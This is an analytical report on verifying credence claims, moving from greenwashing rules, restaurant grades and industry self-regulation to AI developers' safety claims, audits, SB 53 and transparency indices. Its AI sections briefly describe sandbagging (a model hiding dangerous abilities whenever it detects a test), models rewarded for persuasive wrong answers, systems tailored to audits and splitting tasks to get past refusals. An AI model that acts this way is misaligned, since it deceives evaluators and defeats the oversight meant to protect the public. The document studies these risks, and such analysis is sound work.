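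The government then decided to loosen the rules. BD&P's *Budget 2025* quotes its November 2025 explanation that they had "created investment uncertainty" and sometimes "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment". According to the law firm Osler, the revised law took effect on 26 March 2026. Companies still need adequate and proper support for claims about their business, but they no longer have to use an internationally recognized method. Private parties can no longer bring cases under that provision. When the government proposed the changes, MLT Aikins understood that the testing requirement for products would stay.

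The withdrawals show that the law affected what companies said, but they don't show whether the deleted claims were false. A company that deleted a claim because it was untrue has no reason to tell the public. Law firms are in a good position to learn why clients delete claims, but those clients are the companies that the law threatens, and these accounts don't count claims before and after the law. The government's suggestion that the law slowed environmental work is more serious than a complaint that companies went silent, and would need evidence on emissions or spending.

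Honest companies may have kept quiet for fear of being wrongly accused. An undefined standard adds to that fear because a company with good evidence cannot be sure that a tribunal will accept its method. Private lawsuits add to it further, since even a company that wins has to pay for its defence.

Researchers could use the reversal to test this explanation. They could collect the claims that companies deleted in 2024, see which ones returned after March 2026, and compare those with the emissions that companies report to the government. If most of the returning claims were accurate, the 2024 rules probably silenced honest companies, but if most were false, the rules had probably been deterring false claims. American companies in the same industries could serve as a comparison group if researchers accounted for changes in politics and environmental law in both countries.

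### Language that nobody can test

When a company makes a claim vaguer instead of deleting it, the change is harder to notice. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) tries to measure such vagueness in American companies' conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2019. It searches the transcripts for environmental words, such as "emissions" and "recycling", and examines the ten words on either side. It adds a point for each word that earlier research on executives associates with deception, subtracts one for each word associated with truthfulness, and then adjusts the total for the length of the call.

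This method measures how people speak without checking whether they are telling the truth, so its score is better evidence of vagueness than of deception. One of the study's examples of more deceptive language comes from the head of Darling Ingredients, who said in 2009 that the company was continuing "to make progress" on renewable energy. For less deceptive language, the study quotes the head of VWR, a laboratory supplier, listing the company's sustainability awards. The list is more specific, but a company could recite its awards and leave out its pollution, which is selective disclosure.

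The study compares this score with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Companies that released more per dollar of sales used vaguer language about the environment. The relationship is modest, since companies that polluted one standard deviation more used language that was vaguer by about 11% of a standard deviation.

Changes to the inventory provide a better test. Between 2011 and 2019, the government added chemicals to the list that factories must report, so some companies suddenly looked dirtier even if their factories had not changed. *Strategic Environmental Deception* compares these companies with others in the same industries that had no new chemicals to report. Over the following five years, the affected companies' language became vaguer by about 16% of a standard deviation on average.

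| Period after the new chemicals joined the list | Change in vagueness score relative to comparison companies |
|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | +0.064 |
| Years 3 to 5 | −0.013 |

The later figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the increase seems to have been temporary. Perhaps companies were vague while the pollution data still surprised investors, then found that vagueness no longer helped. They may also have faced more awkward questions at first. Either way, better information about pollution did not immediately make companies talk about it more plainly.

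The timing within each year points in a similar direction. Factories must report their releases for one year by 1 July of the next. The link between pollution and vague language was clear in calls before that date and almost absent afterwards, which suggests that companies are vaguer when investors cannot yet check. But the difference between the two halves of the year is only borderline significant if one treats the two estimates as independent. The yearly schedule of annual reports and shareholder meetings could also affect how managers talk.

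Large investors did not seem to discourage vague language. The link between vague language and pollution was stronger at companies where investment funds and other institutions held more of the shares. These investors have the money to check claims, but they are also the audience a company most wants to impress, so their attention may increase what a company gains from a claim more than it increases the chance of detection.

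### The European ban on generic claims

The EU's ban on unfounded green claims comes from Directive 2024/825 and has applied since 27 September 2026. The directive adds several practices to the EU's list of those that are always unfair to consumers, including making generic environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly", "green" or "climate friendly", without being able to show recognised excellent environmental performance. A company can show this with, for example, the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent.

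A claim is no longer generic if the company specifies it clearly and prominently in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a statement that the packaging was made entirely with renewable energy is specific. The company could still be lying about the energy, but an inspector would know which records to ask for. The directive therefore makes inspectors more likely to detect a false claim without requiring more inspections.

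The directive also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part of it. This covers much of what TerraChoice called the "hidden trade-off". A maker of bottles with recycled caps may no longer call the bottles recycled, but it can still advertise the caps and say nothing about the energy used to make the rest of the bottle. Companies also can't use carbon offsets to claim that a product has a neutral effect on the climate, so consumers don't have to judge whether the offsets were sound.

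Under these rules, a company that used to call its products "green" can make a specific claim, use a recognised label or say nothing. Companies with a real but modest improvement can describe it exactly. Those with nothing to describe will probably say nothing, which would help buyers but not the environment. Companies that could earn a label may decide that it is now worth the work, which is the most direct way the ban could improve actual quality.

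The ban is too recent for anyone to know which response is most common. Counting the packages that still say "green" would show whether companies obeyed, but not what replaced the word. To learn that, researchers would need to photograph the same products before and after the ban and follow those that dropped the claim.

### Restaurant grades and food poisoning

The best-known evidence that publishing quality ratings improves quality comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card in the window showing their latest hygiene inspection grade. Much of what the inspectors check is close to a credence attribute, because diners can see whether a table is dirty but not whether the chicken was properly refrigerated.

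Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. The fall in admissions is more convincing than the rise in scores, because a restaurant can tidy up for an inspector and an inspector can be generous when a point or two decides the grade. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that diners had not merely moved to better ones.

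Using more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the earlier result, that Los Angeles's restaurant grades reduced illness, did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen whatever the county did. Illness fell in the same way in other southern California counties, although none of them had changed how they graded restaurants.

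This reanalysis removes the strongest evidence that the higher scores reflected safer food. It is therefore uncertain whether diners became less likely to fall ill, even though Los Angeles had a measured outcome, a published result and a rule against hiding it. The reanalysis does not prove that the cards had no effect on hygiene, because hospital admissions are a crude measure. Many people catch food poisoning at home, and few go to hospital with it.

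### The chemical industry's own programme

The chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but for many years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

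King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that the programme attracted companies that wanted the reputation without the effort, and that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants owned by non-members.

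Without a comparison to non-members, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. Toxic releases were falling across the whole industry, so the association could truthfully report lower pollution among its members.

In 2005, the association began to require certification by outside auditors. This made it harder for a member to ignore the programme, but the auditors mainly check whether a company has the required management system, not how much its plants release. A company can have excellent procedures and still pollute heavily. The company also usually pays its certifier, so the certifier has the same reasons to be lenient as other auditors hired by firms.

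Any study of the effects of certification would have to keep tracking companies that left the association to avoid it. Otherwise, the average member could become cleaner only because the worst members had left.

### Carbon reports and lower emissions

Downar and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, studied the same British disclosure rule as de Bettignies and colleagues, but measured companies' emissions instead of their environmental claims. After the rule took effect, British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of a comparison group of European companies, which suggests that disclosure can reduce pollution. The British companies' gross profit margins did not change significantly.

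This result counts against the possibility that British companies' claims grew more slowly because the companies were doing less for the environment. If the two studies describe the same companies, their claims became more modest while their environmental performance improved.

But the two studies are only partly comparable. Downar and colleagues took their emissions data from plants in the EU's carbon trading scheme, while the British rule should have mattered most for the claims of companies outside it. Emissions from plants in the scheme were already public. For these companies, the rule mainly put the total in the annual report, where investors and journalists were more likely to see it. The improvement may therefore have come more from making existing information harder to ignore than from disclosing new information.

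### Investors who demand cleaner plants

Investors can also press for improvement directly. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, studied a campaign by New York City's pension funds that pressured companies by proposing rules to let shareholders nominate directors. They matched each company targeted on environmental grounds with a similar one in the same industry, then tracked toxic releases at both companies' plants.

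Releases at the targeted companies' plants fell by an average of 15% relative to the matched companies' plants. The two groups had followed similar trends before the campaign, and the gap opened gradually afterwards and lasted. Production did not fall. The companies had changed their processes, installed systems to prevent leaks and spent more on pollution control.

Companies report their own releases to the inventory, so they could have reported lower releases without polluting less. Naaraayanan and colleagues checked government air monitors within two miles of the plants. Harmful pollution had fallen there too, compared with pollution near the matched companies' plants. This makes it unlikely that the companies changed only their reports.

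The improvement cost the targeted companies money. Their profits fell, and their share prices dropped around the time most investors learned of the proposals. This supports Kim and Lyon's view that shareholders can dislike environmental spending, and explains why the companies had not cut their pollution voluntarily.

The funds demanded a change and threatened the people in charge rather than checking whether companies' claims were true, so the study is better evidence about pressure to perform than about deterring overstatement. The content of the demand, and not just the attention, also seems to have mattered, because companies that the campaign targeted for other reasons did not become cleaner. Naaraayanan and colleagues warn against expecting the same results from targeting companies at random, because the funds chose theirs deliberately.

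### What improvement seems to require

These cases differ in whether anyone measured an outcome, whether the public saw it, and whether a firm could avoid trouble by saying nothing.

| Case | Outcome measured | Result public | Penalty for silence | Change in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | Inspection score | Yes | Yes | Higher scores, no reliable fall in illness |
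| Responsible Care before 2005 | Not by the programme | Not by the programme | No | Slower improvement than non-members |
| British carbon rule | Emissions | Yes | Weak | Emissions down about 8% |
| Pension fund campaign | Toxic releases | Yes | Yes, through pressure on directors | Releases down about 15% |
| Gujarat audits | Pollution | Only to the regulator | Yes, on paper | Lower pollution, mainly at the dirtiest plants |

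The evidence best supports monitoring that measures an outcome. Outcomes were measured in each case where pollution fell, while Responsible Care relied on promises about procedures. But Los Angeles also measured an outcome, and its restaurant inspection scores rose without reliable evidence of better health. The measure has to be close to the harm itself. The tonnes of a toxic chemical leaving a factory are closer to the harm than an inspector's impression of a kitchen.

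Publication seems useful but not essential. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution although the audit reports went only to the regulator, which could cut off their electricity. In Britain and New York, investors could act on the published figures. Publication probably matters most when no regulator has the power or the will to respond, and much less when nobody outside the firm can put pressure on it.

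The case for penalizing firms that stay silent rests mostly on indirect evidence. British companies' emissions fell even though companies could leave them out of their reports if they explained why, perhaps because most large companies chose to report. In Canada, many companies deleted web pages to escape the new rules. If a penalty applies only to claims, a firm with a poor record can avoid it by making none. A firm that must report its emissions every year has to keep publishing a high figure until it cuts them.

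## AI developers' safety claims and who can check them

AI companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing its test results, risks and safeguards. Customers can judge whether the model writes good code, but not whether the company looked hard for signs that the model could help someone build a weapon. Much of a system card therefore concerns a credence attribute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that careful developers pay for safety work while less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

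### What an outsider could verify

Safety claims range from figures that an outsider could reproduce to judgements that no test could refute. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | "Answers 72% of a public set of security questions" | The same model version and test settings |
| Strength of a safeguard | "Blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons" | The finished product, and permission and skill to attack it |
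| Promise about procedure | "We review every model before our own staff use it" | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Overall judgement | "The risk is low" | The evidence, and a definition of "low" |

Test scores are the easiest claims to check, but an accurate score can still mislead. The model's training data may have included the test questions, or the developer may have run ten tests and published only the best three (selective disclosure). Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely show whether a developer softened or withheld bad results.

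The strength of a safeguard depends on the whole product, including the filters that screen requests and the staff who watch for misuse. Outsiders can attack the product and report what gets through. But a failed attack is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

People outside an AI company may have no evidence of whether it kept a promise about its safety procedures, but an auditor with access to its records could often check in a day. How well such a promise can be verified depends mainly on whom the company gives access.

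A claim that a model is "low risk" is as hard to refute as "kind to the planet" unless the developer says what would count as high risk. That requires a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm and how, but developers and evaluators usually don't publish a substantial one. The same evidence can also support very different summaries. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves. The models could not carry out the full plan but completed many of the steps, so a developer could truthfully have reported either finding alone.

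### Claims that the developer cannot be sure of

Unlike a cannery, which knows how it catches its tuna, an AI developer may not know how safe its own model is, partly because testing is limited. If 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, since a safeguard that weak would pass such a test about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

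More testing reduces this uncertainty only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform poorly in tests for strategic reasons, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a dangerous ability whenever it detects a test will pass a million tests of the same kind as easily as 300.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that common training methods can reward a model for persuasive but wrong answers. A developer that judges the model by how convincing its answers look may then overrate it.

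An incorrect safety claim is not always an overstatement. If the developer had good reason to believe the claim, punishing the developer is closer to a false alarm. But a developer that expects a bad result may avoid running a safety test, as a manufacturer may avoid measuring its emissions.

### The monitors and their terms

No monitor of AI developers combines deep access, independent funding, freedom to publish and the power to punish. The table shows typical terms in late 2026.

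| Monitor | Access | Paid by | Freedom to publish | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Some models before release, occasionally internal documents | Taxpayers | Limited by agreements with developers | None directly |
| Invited evaluator | Usually the same as a customer's, sometimes more | Donors or the developer | Depends on the contract | Bad publicity, if the contract allows it |
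| Embedded evaluator | Staff and systems inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | None directly |
| Transparency rater | Published documents | Mostly universities and donors | Full | A low score |
| Regulator | Required reports, evidence gathered for lawsuits | Taxpayers | Limited by confidentiality rules | Fines |
| Journalist | Leaks, interviews, public records | Readers and advertisers | Full, within the law | Bad publicity |
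| Employee | Whatever the job involves | The developer | Narrow legal protection | None directly |

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies have found problems which developers then fixed. A few developers have also let government institutes read a model's written reasoning, which most other evaluators never see.

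As of December 2025, most evaluators invited by AI developers could test only the public version of a model. They usually signed confidential contracts, and developers could influence what they tested and published. Some system cards did not name the evaluators. Evaluators also depended on the developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Competitors have the skills for this and may want to find faults, but each may be lenient because it knows the other will soon test its model.

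Embedded evaluators would work inside a company instead of visiting it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes an order of 18 September 2026 in which Governor Gavin Newsom raised the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers at frontier companies. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. An evaluator on site could notice changes that a visitor would miss, but familiarity may make the evaluator more lenient, as the supply-chain audits suggested.

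Employees often know the most about whether an AI developer's safety claims are true. New protections in California cover staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks when they report a danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The protections do not mention journalists. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed contractors from the protections.

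### What the law requires

According to AGORA's copy of the text, California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and report truthfully whether they do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

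The law's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face that penalty. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and the model would have to cause it in one of a few listed ways. False claims about other risks, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence, would have to fall under another law.

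The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest developers that turn out to be wrong, but it makes claims such as "low risk" harder to punish even when they are dishonest, because the Attorney General would have to consider what the developer believed as well as what was true.

SB 53 is better at holding large developers to promises about procedure, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that lies. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to make few promises, or vague ones.

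Some critics expect the ban on false statements to make developers say less. A comment in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum discussion, argues that the safest course for a company is to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk. That is a real risk in interviews and blog posts, but in official documents the law also penalizes silence. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify these redactions where it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

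New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

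Neither of these laws requires a general safety audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) explains that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, included a section on third-party audits that SB 53 dropped. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026 require those who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029, although Newsom's order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on cases where a financial interest could affect their judgement. Most developers do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. Chatbot operators, however, must have independent audits of child safety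 under another new law, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November 2026 California recommended safety standards and continuing oversight of AI developers. It is uncertain how far the state can go, because an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI.

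The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. The article does not cover every statement a company makes to its customers.

The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments seem sensible, but the accord is voluntary and imposes no legal penalty on a company that ignores it.

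### A claim worth $100 million

Suppose a safety claim is worth $100 million to a developer, and exposure would cost it that amount plus a penalty. The threshold from the deterrence view, G/(G + L), is then the detection probability needed to stop a developer that cannot make the claim true. The last column is for a developer that could make the claim true by spending $40 million.

| Penalty | Detection needed if the claim cannot be made true | Detection needed if $40 million would make it true |
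|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the maximum under SB 53) | 99% | 40% |
| $10 million (the maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53) | 91% | 36% |
| $600 million (3% of a turnover of $20 billion) | 14% | 6% |

In this example, California legislators gave up little deterrence when they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Either penalty is small compared with the $100 million the claim is worth, and nearly all the deterrence comes from losing that $100 million.

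That loss is not certain, because the developer may have used the claim to sign contracts and raise money before anyone exposes it. If it could keep half of the $100 million, a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if exposure were certain, because it would still come out $49 million ahead. With a $600 million penalty, keeping half would raise the detection probability needed to deter it only from 14% to about 15%.

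A developer caught lying may lose more from customers leaving than from a court penalty. If exposure also drove away business worth $300 million, a developer facing California's maximum penalty would stop lying once the chance of detection reached 25%. But distrust can spread to other companies, as Brundage and colleagues say it did after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, and losses that fall on competitors do not deter the liar.

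The probability of detection is harder to estimate. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the state's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These staff could probably catch a misreported test score, but would have much more trouble proving that a developer's overall judgement of its own risk was unreasonable.

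### The case for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will not solve this problem, because some important details have to stay secret. For example, a full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could be used to make one. They propose that independent auditors examine this material confidentially and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Financial auditors already do something similar with company accounts.

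The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes decisions. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company. The third is not yet feasible. The fourth would allow the auditor to rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. If the level were stated, readers would know how much to rely on an auditor's approval.

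An audit of this kind would make it easier to detect false claims about procedure, which customers and most evaluators cannot check at all. It could also help careful developers prove they are careful. Outsiders may notice problems that a company's staff have stopped questioning, or that managers in a hurry to launch would prefer to ignore.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. Governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, but private auditors need someone to check them. They therefore recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

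The paper's case rests mostly on lessons from other industries, since auditing of this kind barely exists in AI. Its closest examples include METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the practical difficulties but might also benefit if audits became standard.

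### How an audit can give false assurance

An auditor's findings can all be correct and still mislead the public about how safe a company's AI is. The audit may cover a well-protected public model but not several riskier ones that only staff or selected customers use. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation may still help if someone splits the task across several. Strong security for customers' accounts does not prevent misuse if a thief can copy the model itself and run it without safeguards.

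*Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by the model evaluator Apollo Research, lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the limitations of audits. It also warns that developers may tailor their systems to the audit, which would be a form of selective investment. Hiding the test questions from developers would help, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the auditor chose good ones.

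The value of an audit pass depends on how many bad systems fail. Suppose that 70 of 100 systems meet a standard, and that auditors pass all 70 and half of the other 30. Of the 85 that pass, 82% meet the standard, compared with 70% of all the systems, so a pass is useful to buyers. If the auditors instead pass 27 of the 30 bad systems, the figure is only 72%, and buyers learn almost nothing from a pass. Buyers who treated it as proof would be worse informed than if there had been no audit.

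Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's frequent belief that a clean audit rules out fraud, while they regard their task as more modest. Clearly labeling the level of an AI audit might reduce similar confusion, but a developer could still advertise the word "audited" and leave the level in a footnote.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

Bova and colleagues study how a government could pay private auditors when it cannot tell good from bad. In their model, the law requires every AI company to hire an auditor. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns one unit less than a cursory auditor, who never catches one. Companies see how thorough their auditor is before they decide whether to act safely.

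Bova and colleagues describe two kinds of incentives for auditors. Adversarial incentives pay auditors for each unsafe company they catch. Vigilant incentives pay every auditor but take the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what an auditor earns when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Paid per catch: thorough | Paid per catch: cheap | Paid unless they miss one: thorough | Paid unless they miss one: cheap |
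|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Paying auditors for each violation they catch fails because thorough auditing deters companies from committing violations, leaving the auditor with none to catch. A larger reward does not help. At a payment of 3, thorough auditing would be profitable while companies were always unsafe, but the auditor would again lose 1 once companies responded by behaving safely. An auditor might also invent violations to collect the reward. The 2023 preprint of the paper adds that a reputation system could create the same problem if it gave auditors credit mainly for finding faults.

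Under the alternative, a thorough auditor earns 0.2 because companies are cautious, while a lax auditor loses its payment because they are reckless. The payment must exceed 1, the extra cost of being thorough. The arrangement is not perfectly stable, because once companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a lax auditor earns 1.2 and standards may slip again.

The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a cursory audit misses. If it discovered only one in four, the payment would have to exceed 4 to keep auditors thorough. When disasters are rare, the government might wait many years for one to reveal a bad audit, so it would need to recheck audits itself, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

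In a model by Bova and colleagues, companies race to develop a valuable technology, and skipping safety work makes them faster. If it makes them 1.5 times as fast, companies are collectively better off all being careful when the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. Without auditors, however, they tend to be careful only when the risk exceeds 78%. Thorough auditing is most useful when the risk is between these two figures. The auditor in the model slows an unsafe company to half the speed of a safe one instead of banning it, because Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could shut a powerful company out of the market.

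If skipping safety work quadruples a company's speed, the lower figure rises to 75%, so in the model auditing would do more harm than good at a risk of 50%. This result depends on a narrow definition of what is good for society, because the basic model counts only the companies' gains and losses. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to other people, slowing companies unnecessarily is no longer an important concern.

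They also find that private auditors slow harmless projects less than a government regulator that is always thorough, because auditors give up where they cannot change companies' behaviour. The regulator is better at preventing danger, so which is preferable depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. The main results use 50 AI companies, and the published paper reports that the benefits of paying auditors shrink when there are effectively only about ten. The smaller benefit is probably more realistic, because the most advanced models come from a small number of companies.

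### Who gains from a safer model

A developer may also invest in safety because its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the system gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

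Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. But the supplier may spend too little, because its work helps every agency while it has to bargain with each one over the fee. Suppose the supplier can capture half of the gain, the agencies also do some training, and the supplier's training data are only moderately useful to them (a value of 0.5 for what Tsoy calls transferability). With subscription fees, the supplier then invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

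Larger fines for accidents would increase investment, but by a smaller proportion than the fines. If doubling the training data halves the chance of an accident, doubling the cost of accidents raises the level of safety the agencies choose by 41%. Minimum standards can raise it further, though very strict ones may lead the supplier to leave the market. Subsidies avoid that risk, but taxpayers pay for them.

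Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the subject of SB 53. The agencies in the model also know how much safer the supplier's training has made the product, so they are willing to pay for the improvement. If they had to rely on the supplier's word, the supplier could charge for training it had not done and would have even less incentive to invest.

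## Whether outside checks have changed what AI developers disclose

AI developers have repeatedly published more after outsiders asked questions or found a problem. But more disclosure does not necessarily mean more accurate disclosure or safer models, and researchers have measured the amount of disclosure far more often than its accuracy or the safety of the models.

### Three editions of a transparency index

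The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked AI developers' openness since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that serves many purposes, such as the one behind a chatbot.) Academics at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 items, giving a point for each one it discloses, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage companies to disclose more as well as to measure their openness.

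| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Items | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Much of the rise in disclosure in 2024 came from asking companies for information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies prepared their own reports in 2024 and made new information public on an average of 16.6 items.

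The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers asked stricter questions and scored a different set of companies. The average for the eight companies in both editions (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer) fell only from 53 to 47. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other six lost an average of 15.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's own summary, reports that the 2025 average is still 4 points higher than in 2023.

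Some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta described prohibited behaviours in its technical report on the Llama 2 model, but published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta and OpenAI had been the most open of the six companies scored in all three years, and by 2025 they were the least open. (Wan and colleagues give Meta's 2025 score as both 31 and 28, and Anthropic's as both 46 and 43, but only the higher figures fit the overall average.)

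The index measures how much companies disclose, so a company can earn a point with a wrong figure. Outsiders often cannot check these figures. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published tests of their models' risks at release, but only IBM let outsiders reproduce its tests.

### When researchers contacted the companies

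The researchers sent each company a draft of its 2025 score and gave it a week for an initial response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 items. Their final scores averaged 9.71 points higher than the drafts, a gain equal to almost a quarter of the average final score.

It is unclear how much of the increase was new disclosure. Some companies may only have pointed out documents that the researchers had missed. Companies also have an incentive to challenge only the scoring errors that count against them.

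Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers. They were probably more open to begin with. On six items that anyone could check from public material, they averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others. But that gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so writing a report probably also brought out information companies would otherwise have kept private.

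The clearest example is disclosure of how developers protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about their commitment to protect models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because of the index. The two groups differ, so the proportions are only roughly comparable.

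*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggested that the index, together with other interventions, was making companies more transparent. Since then, the number of companies preparing reports has fallen from 14 to 7. The researchers also scored six companies that had not prepared reports, including Anthropic, but left out ten others they had approached. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score. A company with little to show may be better off with no score than with a low one.

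Customers may have more influence than the researchers. Four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, while seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it.

### Grades for openness and for safety

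The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades safety practice as well as openness. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows some of the grades. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
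|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
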